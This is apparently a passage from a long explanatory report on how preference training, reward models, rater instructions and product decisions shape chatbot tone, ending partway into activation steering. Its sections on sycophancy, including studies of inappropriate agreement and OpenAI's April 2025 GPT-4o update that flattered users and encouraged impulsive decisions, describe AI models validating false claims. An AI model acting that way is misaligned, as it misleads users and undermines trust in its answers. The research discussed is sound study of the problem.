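Suppose the reward model learns only this pooled figure. The odds of preferring the warm reply are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score advantage of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With $1/\beta = 10$, training multiplies the base model's odds of being warm by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Those odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to about 25, so the model is warm 96% of the time, whatever the prompt.

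A reward model that uses the situation gives a very different result. For technical questions, the raters' odds are 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so training multiplies the odds of a warm reply by 0.82¹⁰, or about 0.13. That lowers them to 0.06, a probability of about 5%. For grief, the multiplier is in the tens of millions.

| Situation | Raters who prefer warm | Warm replies, pooled reward | Warm replies, reward that uses the situation |
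|---|---|---|---|
| Grief | 85% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| Technical | 45% | 96% | 5% |

The base model, the raters and the strength of optimisation are the same in both columns, so preference training doesn't by itself prevent a model from matching its tone to the situation. An ordinary reward model could learn the right-hand column, unless the data contain few conversations about grief or the model's shared parameters mostly capture that warmth is popular in general.

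The right-hand column also exaggerates small majorities. Technical users prefer curt replies by only 55 to 45, yet they get them 95% of the time. With weaker optimisation, at $\beta = 1$, they would get warm replies 26% of the time. But weaker optimisation also preserves more of the base model's habits, so grieving users would get curt replies 29% of the time.

The 96% depends on how the developer counts votes as well as on what most raters prefer. Suppose the developer asks many of the same raters about each prompt and keeps only the majority's choice. Every grief prompt then counts for warmth and every technical prompt counts against it. A reward model that ignores the situation would give warmth a win rate of only 37.5%. A chatbot trained with that reward model would be curt with everyone, giving warm replies less than 1% of the time.

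Adapting tone to the situation helps individual users less than the table might suggest. If users share the raters' tastes, the chatbot that is warm 96% of the time gives people the tone they prefer in 59% of conversations, and the one that uses the situation does so in 66%. No rule based on the situation alone could beat 66%, because 15% of grieving users want a curt reply and 45% of technical users want a warm one.

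### Familiar wording

So far the raters' tastes have concerned warmth itself. They may also prefer whatever sounds familiar. *Verbalized Sampling*, the paper that proposed the prompting method of that name, calls this typicality bias and connects it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and what is easy to process. It models the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

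where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how well the reply does its job, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is noise that depends only on the prompt and so doesn't affect comparisons. The base model's log probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained to predict text gives high probability to typical text. Substituting this reward into the exponential tilt gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

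If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the exponent matters. Any exponent above 1 makes common replies more common. If the base model gives two equally good replies 70% and 30% of the time, an exponent of 2 changes the split to 84% and 16%.

To check that $\alpha$ is positive, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and found that the more predictable reply tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 when they used the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B to measure predictability, and at 0.65 when they used the pretrained version of GLM 4.5.

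That is decent evidence of a preference for predictable text, but equally correct replies can still differ in quality, and a well-organised reply may be both easier to predict and more useful. The estimates also can't go directly into the exponent, because they come from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole reply. The formula also assumes that the model used to measure familiarity is the starting point for preference training. In practice, that starting point has usually been fine-tuned on example conversations, so the replies it rates as most probable may differ from those a pretrained model would.

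Typicality bias explains why a model's tone becomes uniform better than it explains why the tone becomes friendly. In the example above, the base model was curt 70% of the time, so a preference for familiar replies would make it curter. The bias would favour warmth only if warm replies were already the norm. Fine-tuning on examples written in one helpful tone, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, could make warm replies the norm before preference training begins.

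### Preference collapse and the pull of the base model

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues used the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores a minority's preference. In their simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one reply and 49% prefer the other. A model trained to maximise reward, with no penalty for departing from the base model, will give the first reply every time, even if the reward model perfectly reflects the 51–49 split.

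The KL penalty prevents this but keeps some of the base model's leanings. In the worked example, 60% of raters prefer warmth, but the base model is warm only 30% of the time. Training on the pooled reward with $\beta = 1$ would raise that to 39%, and strong optimisation would raise it to 96%. Setting $1/\beta$ near 3 happens to give about 59%, but a base model with a different starting rate would need a different value.

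GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that if two replies have the same reward, their relative probabilities stay the same as in the base model, however small $\beta$ is. They conclude that the objective causes the loss of variety, so a better optimisation algorithm would only reach the narrow target more accurately. They propose raising the reward of good replies that the base model rarely gives, so that all good replies become equally likely.

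Xiao and colleagues instead changed the penalty so that the model would give each reply in proportion to the preferences in the reward model. On two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, this reduced the mismatch with those preferences by 29% and 41%. The theory behind the change assumes that training finds the best solution exactly and that the reward model represents preferences correctly.

Matching proportions makes sense for a model that simulates an opinion poll, but applied to tone it can give fewer people what they prefer. If 60% of raters prefer a warm tone, a chatbot that was warm in a random 60% of conversations would match that split exactly, but it would give people their preferred tone only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A chatbot that is almost always warm would do so 59% of the time.

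### Preference training isn't the only stage that narrows a model

Preference training can narrow a model's tone in these ways, but it may not be the only cause. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested Olmo 3, a family of open models, after each training stage. They drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning.

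| Change in variety, as a share of the base model's | Fine-tuning | DPO | Later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | −62% | −4% | +4% |
| Ordinary assistants | −38% | −23% | −5% |

DPO is the only preference training here, because the later stage rewarded answers that a program could check. In both lines, fine-tuning on examples reduced variety more than DPO did. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines largely to data, since the reasoning models were trained on the outputs of two other models and the ordinary assistants on a broader mix. The comparison is imperfect, because fine-tuning for the assistants started from the fine-tuned reasoning model. There may also have been little variety left for DPO to remove in a model whose outputs had already narrowed.

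Losing variety did not always make the output worse. On creative writing, both lines lost 63% of their variety, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The variety measurements also concern repetition, not tone.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more gradual pattern in the older OLMo-2. They asked models to pick answers at random with stated probabilities and measured how far the picks were from those probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.24 for the pretrained model, 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after the final stage. It also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a version of Mistral 7B whose developer describes fine-tuning but no RLHF. Preference training probably adds to the narrowing but isn't necessary for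 it.

### Verbalized sampling, and why variety isn't enough

Verbalized sampling can recover some variety without retraining the model. The user asks for a joke about coffee, for example, and adds something like "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". If typicality bias leads the model to return the most typical answer to any request, asking for one joke will produce a well-worn joke, but asking for a distribution will produce a spread of jokes, because that is the typical answer to such a request.

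In tests on poems, stories and jokes, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that its method produced replies with 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in meaning as a direct request did. The method recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Setting a lower probability in the prompt, such as "below 0.01", makes the replies more unusual. The basic version reduced quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, but asking the model to reason first largely avoided this in the larger ones.

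Human raters agreed that the replies were more varied. On a scale from 1 to 4, the diversity of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01 with verbalized sampling. Asking for several jokes without mentioning probabilities scored 2.93, so most of the benefit for jokes came from asking for more than one. Probabilities made a bigger difference for poems. Verbalized sampling scored 2.39, while direct requests for either one poem or several scored 2.07 or lower.

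Jang and colleagues independently support the idea that a model may have learned about variety that its answers don't show. They used GPT-4o to predict how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. The error, on the same 0-to-1 scale, was 0.46 when they had it play 100 different people and added up the answers, and 0.22 when they asked it once for the percentages. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or other changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but they tested switching off a model's reasoning, not asking for a distribution.

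Greater variety in a model's answers isn't necessarily meaningful. In *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) tried to make ten open models answer like a population of different people on tasks such as matching words to colours. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompt increased diversity more than adding descriptions of different people, and no model came close to human diversity overall.

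Verbalized sampling can produce a warm reply, a neutral one and a blunt one. Returning one at random would have the same problem as matched proportions. The listed probabilities don't help, because they describe how common each reply is, not how well it suits the person asking. The grieving user who hates sympathy needs the blunt reply every time. To pick it, the chatbot needs an instruction from that user or evidence of their taste.

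## What raters, automated judges and developers reward

If raters like friendliness, preference training could certainly amplify that preference. This is a common explanation for friendly chatbots, but it is less clear that raters have the preference, because much of the evidence people cite concerns other traits.

Friendliness, agreement, human-likeness and verbosity are separate traits, so a preference for one is weak evidence of a preference for another. Suppose the applicant with the rejected cover letter writes back, "The letter's fine. They just don't hire people over fifty." A reply can be friendly and disagree ("I'm sorry, that's a horrible thing to suspect. But the letter does leave out your budget experience") or cold and agree ("Correct. The letter is adequate"). It can also sound human without being friendly ("Honestly? I got bored on page one"), and any of these replies could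 be padded to three times its length.

### Do raters choose agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether people preferred agreement in three public datasets of reply comparisons. In HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. The Chatbot Arena votes come from visitors to the site now called Arena. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four replies.

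Agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault, so the researchers built an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies) that assesses the user's claim before it assesses the reply. The judge labels the claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or an unverifiable personal experience. It also records how open the user seems to criticism and how much harm a mistake could do. Then it rates the reply's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). It flags a reply for inappropriate agreement, which is how the study defines sycophancy, if the reply fails to challenge a claim that needs challenging, but not for kind wording alone.

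Three of the researchers labelled 299 replies to validate the grader, which matched their majority label on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a reply that the majority had accepted. Its absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably too high, though comparisons between two groups of replies should be less affected. On another 99 examples, it matched the experts' agreed label 92 times. In both tests, the labellers discussed their disagreements before settling on labels, which may have made the grader's task look more clear-cut than it is.

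The grader scored every sampled conversation in which the user made a claim. The last column below leaves out ties.

| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap, in points | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

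Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and ties were the most common result in all three datasets. But strong optimisation can greatly amplify a 59% preference. If a reward model learned that preference and applied it in every situation, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable reply by about 35. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on whether the reward model learns when agreement is appropriate.

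The agreement that raters preferred was often appropriate. When the user had made a valid factual claim, the gap in agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The gap in inappropriate agreement was much smaller, at 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters also tended to reject replies that wrongly challenged the user. In Chatbot Arena, this tendency measured 4.1 points, about twice the tendency to choose inappropriate agreement. Some of the raters' apparent preference for flattery is therefore a dislike of needless contradiction.

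When users made invalid claims about morals or other people, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. The Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own messages, which may explain some of the difference, but the datasets also differ in their topics, users and instructions. The study didn't train a model on any of these choices, so it didn't measure how much sycophancy they would produce.

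### Do raters choose a human-like tone?

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found that people tend to choose the less human-like reply. Their measure, HumT, uses GPT-2, a small early language model, to compare how probable a text $s$ is after different openings:

$$T(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

"Hello!" gets a positive score because it comes from people more often than from things, while a block of code gets a negative one. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters, so openings like "Happy to help!" affect the score especially strongly. Four annotators rated text samples for human-likeness, and their ratings agreed with the scores more than chance would predict.

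Across five datasets with more than 400,000 examples, preferred replies scored lower on average on HumT, a measure of how human-like text sounds. The largest difference was in PRISM, at about 4%. For greetings, preferred replies scored higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The five datasets included HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena votes, where people also tended to prefer more agreeable replies, so agreeableness and human-likeness should be treated as separate traits.

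The same method gives a rough score for warmth by comparing openings such as "The friend said" and "The enemy said". Preferred replies scored lower on warmth too. This is the closest these studies come to directly testing the claim that raters like friendliness, and the result is evidence against it.

This test doesn't isolate the effect of sounding human, though, because the replies in a pair often came from different models, and the more human-like one was sometimes a worse answer. In one example, a user asks how to make some code asynchronous, and a reply that explains how beats one that says "No problem, I can help you with that!" One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, also contains ratings by an AI model, so it isn't direct evidence of what users prefer.

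Cheng and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using DPO to train a version of Llama 3 8B to sound less human. They chose 500 prompts where the new version's reply was noticeably less human-like than the original model's, and three people judged each pair. The less human-like reply won 40% of the time and the original 36%, which is too close to show a preference. Some annotators liked the original for being "friendly" and "personable", while others found it "too friendly". People who preferred the new version often said it was less wordy, so wordiness may explain part of the apparent dislike of human-like replies.

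What people say they want can also differ from what they choose. Most PRISM respondents who mentioned human-likeness said they wanted it, but the choices in PRISM tended to favor less humanlike replies. Few people mentioned it, so the two results may largely describe different people. Someone could also want a humanlike assistant and still reject a chatty reply that doesn't answer the question.

### What reward models and judges add

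A reward model can favour a trait more strongly than the people whose choices it learned from. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each trait, GPT-4o rewrote replies to 100 questions to exaggerate the trait, then rewrote the results to remove it. The study compared the two rewrites, rather than one rewrite and the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Four reward models, three LLM judges and human raters chose between the versions, with three human judgements per pair.

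The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People also tended to prefer lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the majority more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

For sycophancy, the exaggerated replies were full of praise ("You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"), so this part of the study concerns flattery as much as agreement. People chose the flattering version about half the time, while the LLM judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. The reward models chose it about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs, which a developer would miss by comparing only the overall rates.

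Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these biases to the comparisons the reward models were trained on. When only one of two replies contained a list, the reply with the list was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight preference that seems to have become strong in the reward models. When the team added training examples in which the exaggerated reply loses, the reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models hadn't overrated to begin with.

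These results come from 100 questions per trait, each a single English message. They help explain why chatbots sound orderly and noncommittal, but not why they sound friendly, since jargon is far from friendly.

An LLM judge can also go wrong because of its instructions, even when they are meant to encourage kindness. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 desirable-sounding values, such as supportiveness and empathy, and had Claude Opus write a grading rubric for each. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

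For each value, the researchers also produced a rubric that favoured its opposite. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, using scores from a judge that applied one rubric or the other. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After 1,000 steps, the researchers tested each copy on 3,328 messages designed to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim.

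| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.9% |
| Neutral | 37.9% |
| Favours the value's opposite | 36.9% |

The gap between emphasising and suppressing a value averaged 2.95 points and was positive for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped.

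This is good evidence that a carelessly worded rubric can teach a model to agree. But the researchers had searched for values likely to cause trouble, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. The model trained with the neutral rubric also agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so most of the problem had another source. In a separate test, adding a user profile to the prompt raised inappropriate agreement more than the rubrics did.

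A developer who wants a warm model should check what the rubric counts as warmth. A reply can meet the criterion "acknowledges the user's disappointment" while still correcting the user, whereas "validates the user's view" rewards agreement. Even a carefully worded rubric may not be enough, since an Oxford experiment found that training models to be warm can itself make them more sycophantic.

### Tone as a deliberate choice

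A developer can also choose to make a chatbot friendly. Character training builds chosen traits into a model's weights, so the model shows them without being prompted to. Lambert notes in *Crafting Model Character and Products*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, that Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 to encourage traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness.

Amanda Askell, who leads work on Claude's character, described character training in an interview that Lambert quotes. Researchers write a description of a trait. The model then writes user messages that would bring out the trait, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the description. Askell said this part of the process uses no human data, though Anthropic's researchers check how each trait changes the model's behaviour. A model could therefore become warmer through character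 training even if no rater had chosen a warm reply. Lambert points out that there was still little public research on character training in mid-2026, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it contributes.

Companies also tell raters what tone to reward. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on leaked training documents that instructed contractors on Google and Meta projects to flag replies that sounded preachy, and in some cases to rewrite them. One Google project, codenamed Mint, gave contractors sample replies to avoid. Comparisons collected under such rules partly reflect the company's preferences. The rules could also affect content if a rater can't tell a lecture from a necessary correction.

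OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how the company intends its models to behave, including their default personality and style. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well OpenAI's models follow it. In an earlier version, OpenAI described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that a new version had dropped some of the language about kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, a change labelled as deleting style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a style. But the new version lists "act with care" among its five main values. A change to the document also doesn't prove that the models' tone changed.

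OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default tone more than once. It made GPT-5 less formal after users complained that it was cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. The company said its tests showed no increase in flattery, although the update made phrases like "good question" more common. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was more conversational still. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) lists its new style presets, including "Friendly", "Efficient" and "Candid".

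OpenAI's February 2026 update was meant to give ChatGPT a "more measured, contextually appropriate tone", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*. In May, GPT-5.5 Instant brought shorter replies with fewer emojis and follow-up questions, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to* that OpenAI had made the same model more conversational by late June. Raters' tastes are unlikely to have changed direction that often in under a year. Product decisions, some of them made in response to complaints, more plausibly explain the changes.

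### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers' deliberate choices and user feedback can also combine to make a model's tone worse. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had tried to improve the model's default personality and had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

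OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

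In a hypothetical example, a flattering reply scores two points lower than an honest one on the main signal and three points higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering reply loses by one point (0.8 × −2 + 0.2 × 3 = −1). If the two signals have equal weight, the same scores put the flattering reply ahead by half a point.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said each change to GPT-4o may have contributed to its sycophancy, but it published no experiment that separated their effects. The episode therefore doesn't prove that thumbs-up data made the model sycophantic, although people often cite it as proof. The data is still a plausible cause, because a user can tell at once whether a reply is pleasant but may take weeks to find out that it was bad advice.

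OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what training had just optimised. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later promised to let concerns about personality block a release even when test results are good.

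### Finding the source in a particular model

A developer whose chatbot is too friendly can do better than guess which of these causes is to blame. The comparisons are a good place to start. The developer labels both replies in each pair for warmth, agreement, human-likeness, length and correctness, and then estimates how much each trait affects the choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\big[f_k(y_1) - f_k(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

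Here $f_k(y)$ is the amount of trait $k$ in reply $y$, and $w_k$ is its weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score split into traits. If warmth has a positive weight once the other traits are included, raters probably rewarded warmth itself. The weights should be estimated separately for each situation and set of rater instructions. The estimate for warmth will be unreliable if nearly every warm reply in the data is also long, because no calculation can separate traits that always occur together.

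Paired rewrites avoid that problem. The developer has a model produce warm and neutral versions of the same replies, using the double rewrite described above, and checks that the facts and advice match. People then choose between the versions, and the reward model scores both. If people pick the warm version 50% of the time and the reward model scores it higher 80% of the time, the reward model favors warmth more than people do. With 100 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points, so detecting small differences takes many more pairs.

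Finally, the developer can give the same prompts to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage of training, and see where warmth rises. These tests should leave out the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the conversation, because it can also affect tone. OpenAI's first remedy for GPT-4o was to change that prompt, which it could do within hours and without retraining.

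| Finding | Likely source |
|---|---|
| The model is already warm before preference training | Fine-tuning examples |
| Raters choose the warmer of two otherwise similar replies | Raters' taste, or their instructions |
| The reward model or judge favours warm rewrites more than people do | The reward model, or the judge's rubric |
| The reward model favours warmth only slightly, but warmth rises sharply in training | Strong optimisation |
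| Warmth rises during character training | The developer's chosen traits |
| Warmth disappears without the system prompt | The system prompt |

Several of these can be true of one model. If a stage changed more than one thing, the developer has to retrain with one change left out at a time and compare each version with the full update. Testing each change only on its own isn't enough. OpenAI did that before the April release, and each change looked beneficial.

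## Setting tone with instructions, profiles and activation steering

There are ways to change a chatbot's tone without more preference training. The easiest is to tell the model what tone to use. A system can also give the model a written summary of the user, or a developer can alter the model's internal activations. Leah, an invented user who runs a company's payroll and keeps bees, illustrates each method's shortcomings. She wants brief, plain answers at work but likes to chat about her hives.

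### Tone settings in late 2026

ChatGPT has the most detailed menus. Under "Base style and tone", OpenAI offers a default and six alternatives: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice applies to every chat, including existing ones. Separate controls, described in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, let users ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. Turning the warmth down is meant to leave a reply just as long and complete, but OpenAI's examples show how hard this is. When a user asks for interview tips, the cooler reply suggests researching the company and confirming logistics, and the warmer one mentions neither.

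Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* announces the end of most of Claude's preset styles, namely Concise, Explanatory and Formal. Users' own styles become "skills", which users turn on in settings and call with a typed command. Users can also describe the tone they want in standing instructions. Some of these apply to every conversation and others only to chats within one project, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains.

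Google also relies mainly on written instructions. People who use Gemini in Workspace, Google's office software, can save up to 1,000 instructions, including a preferred tone (*Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*). Google first offered this in Docs, then in Gmail, Sheets, Slides, Drive and Chat (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). The standalone Gemini app keeps its own list of preferences (*Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026) reported that Google was testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's voice, but Google hadn't confirmed a release.

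These settings take users almost no effort and require no data about them, but they don't guarantee a tone. Anthropic points out that an output style in Claude Code, its programming tool, is an instruction and isn't enforced.

### Why one setting can't fit two situations

A preset reflects the user's choice but adapts little to the situation. OpenAI recommends the Efficient preset for technical tasks and troubleshooting. In that preset, OpenAI's sample reply to someone worried about an unanswered message begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." A user who chose Efficient for help with code may not want that tone when upset.

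Leah has the same problem. In a made-up example, raters score chattiness from 1 to 7, and each preset shifts every reply's score by the same amount.

| Setting | Work (target 2) | Bees (target 6) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Efficient | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Friendly | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |

No preset beats the default. Leah's targets are four points apart and the chatbot's replies are one point apart, so if a preset moves both replies by the same amount, their errors still add up to at least three points. A preset can do better if she uses the chatbot mostly for one thing. If 80% of her conversations are about work, Efficient has an average error of 0.6, compared with 1.8 for the default. A fixed setting therefore suits people who want the same tone in every situation or who nearly always use the chatbot in the same one.

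Real presets have a few built-in exceptions. ChatGPT's presets don't apply to code or drafts, which follow the request and its context. The setting for fewer emojis still allows some in chatty replies but none in informational ones. But OpenAI chose these exceptions, and Leah can't add one for bees through the menus.

### Writing a conditional instruction

Leah can write her own exception as a standing instruction:

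> When I ask about work (payroll, spreadsheets, tax, emails to colleagues), answer in at most five plain sentences, with no greeting, compliments or closing offer. When I ask about beekeeping, be chatty. You can digress or ask what I've seen in the hives. If you can't tell which it is, answer briefly and offer more. If something has gone badly wrong, don't be breezy. Never leave out a correction or a warning to save space.

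The instruction lists topics so that the model doesn't have to guess what "professional contexts" covers. "At most five plain sentences" is easier to check than "concise". The last sentence protects the content, since a model told to be brief may drop a caveat that Leah needs. She should test the instruction in a new chat, because OpenAI applies custom instruction changes only to future conversations. She should include some messages that don't fit neatly into either category, such as a question about tax on the honey she sells.

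This method is weak because Leah has to foresee every case. She probably won't add the line about things going wrong until she has reported a dead colony and received a cheerful digression on queen-rearing. The instruction also applies equally to all work, although she may want a longer explanation when she's learning new payroll software.

She could avoid some of the guesswork by setting a separate tone for each project or app. In Claude, she could keep one project for payroll and another for bees, each with its own instructions. With Gemini, she could save the plain style in Workspace and the chatty one in the Gemini app, because the two lists of instructions don't sync. The tone would still be wrong if she asked about bees in the payroll project.

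Developers can put the same kind of conditions in the system prompt. They should check more than the tone afterwards, because personality instructions also help control an agent's "decision-making style", according to OpenAI's *Shaping your agent’s personality*.

### Profiles written from past conversations

Many people will never write such an instruction, so some systems write a description of the user instead. A language model summarises what the user's past conversations or choices suggest about them, and the system stores this summary and includes it with later prompts.

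A single-paragraph summary might describe someone like Leah as liking "friendly, concise answers", which is wrong both at work and at the hive. Separate notes could record each preference with the situation it applies to. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude's memory moved in this direction in July, when it switched from a daily summary to individual, categorised entries. Since August, users have been able to view, edit or delete any entry in settings. Profiles can also conflict with presets. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious replies may override the Friendly preset, which could puzzle a user who has forgotten that preference.

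SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, infers a profile from choices between pairs of replies. It has three steps:

1. A language model looks at some of the user's comparisons, guesses which reply the user chose and explains why. The system discards the explanations that came with wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times with different subsets, and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices by the same user.
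2. The model turns those explanations into a persona. For one person who had asked about abortion, the persona described someone who values information, empathy and nuance.
3. The model guesses again with the persona in its prompt, and the system selects the past comparisons that help most as examples.

The persona and examples then go into the prompt of an LLM judge, which predicts the user's choice between two new replies. A chatbot could use the judge to pick from several drafts, or take the persona directly as a profile. Ryan and colleagues tested only the predictions. They used data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and kept comparisons on which five LLM judges had tended to disagree, so the test was deliberately hard. Random guessing would score 50%. The judge in these results was Llama 3.3 70B:

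| Information used | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographics | – | 53.9% |
| List of insights from past chats | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona alone | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples alone | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on many users' choices, not personalised | 71.5% | 63.5% |

The improvement here came from the examples. Using the persona alone scored no better than using no information about the user, and adding the persona to the examples didn't help. The persona helped the smaller Llama 3.1 8B more, at least when the instructions for writing personas had been tuned on the 70B model. On Chatbot Arena, the persona raised the smaller model's accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%, and adding examples raised accuracy to 61.6%. The margins of error are about four points for the Chatbot Arena judges and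 just over one for PRISM.

The unpersonalised reward model beat every personalised judge by a wide margin, though it had the advantage of training on thousands of comparisons from the same platforms. Users' shared preferences were apparently easier to predict than their individual ones, even on comparisons chosen to be contentious. Giving the reward model the personas too raised its scores by less than a point, within the margin of error.

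The personalised judge's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each extra comparison between two and 15, but the median user in that dataset had only seven. If Leah's seven were split evenly between payroll and bees, the system would have three or four from which to infer her taste in each. If all seven came from work, it would probably describe her as someone who likes short answers, and the chatbot would be terse about her hives. Her choices are also ambiguous, because she may have picked the shorter reply only because the longer one got a tax rate wrong.

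A persona can also be so general that it would fit almost anyone. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona was a strong match for what its user had asked for in the PRISM survey. It classified 56% of the 70B model's personas as strong matches. When the researchers paired personas with random users instead, it still classified about 46–47% as strong matches.

Leah can at least read a written profile and correct it. She should do so because models make wrong inferences about real users, and a profile can make a model more sycophantic.

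### Steering the activations

Activation steering changes the model's calculations instead of its prompt. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer uses and adds to. A style can correspond roughly to a direction in the space of those numbers. A developer can find that direction by recording the activations for text in two contrasting styles and looking for the difference between them.

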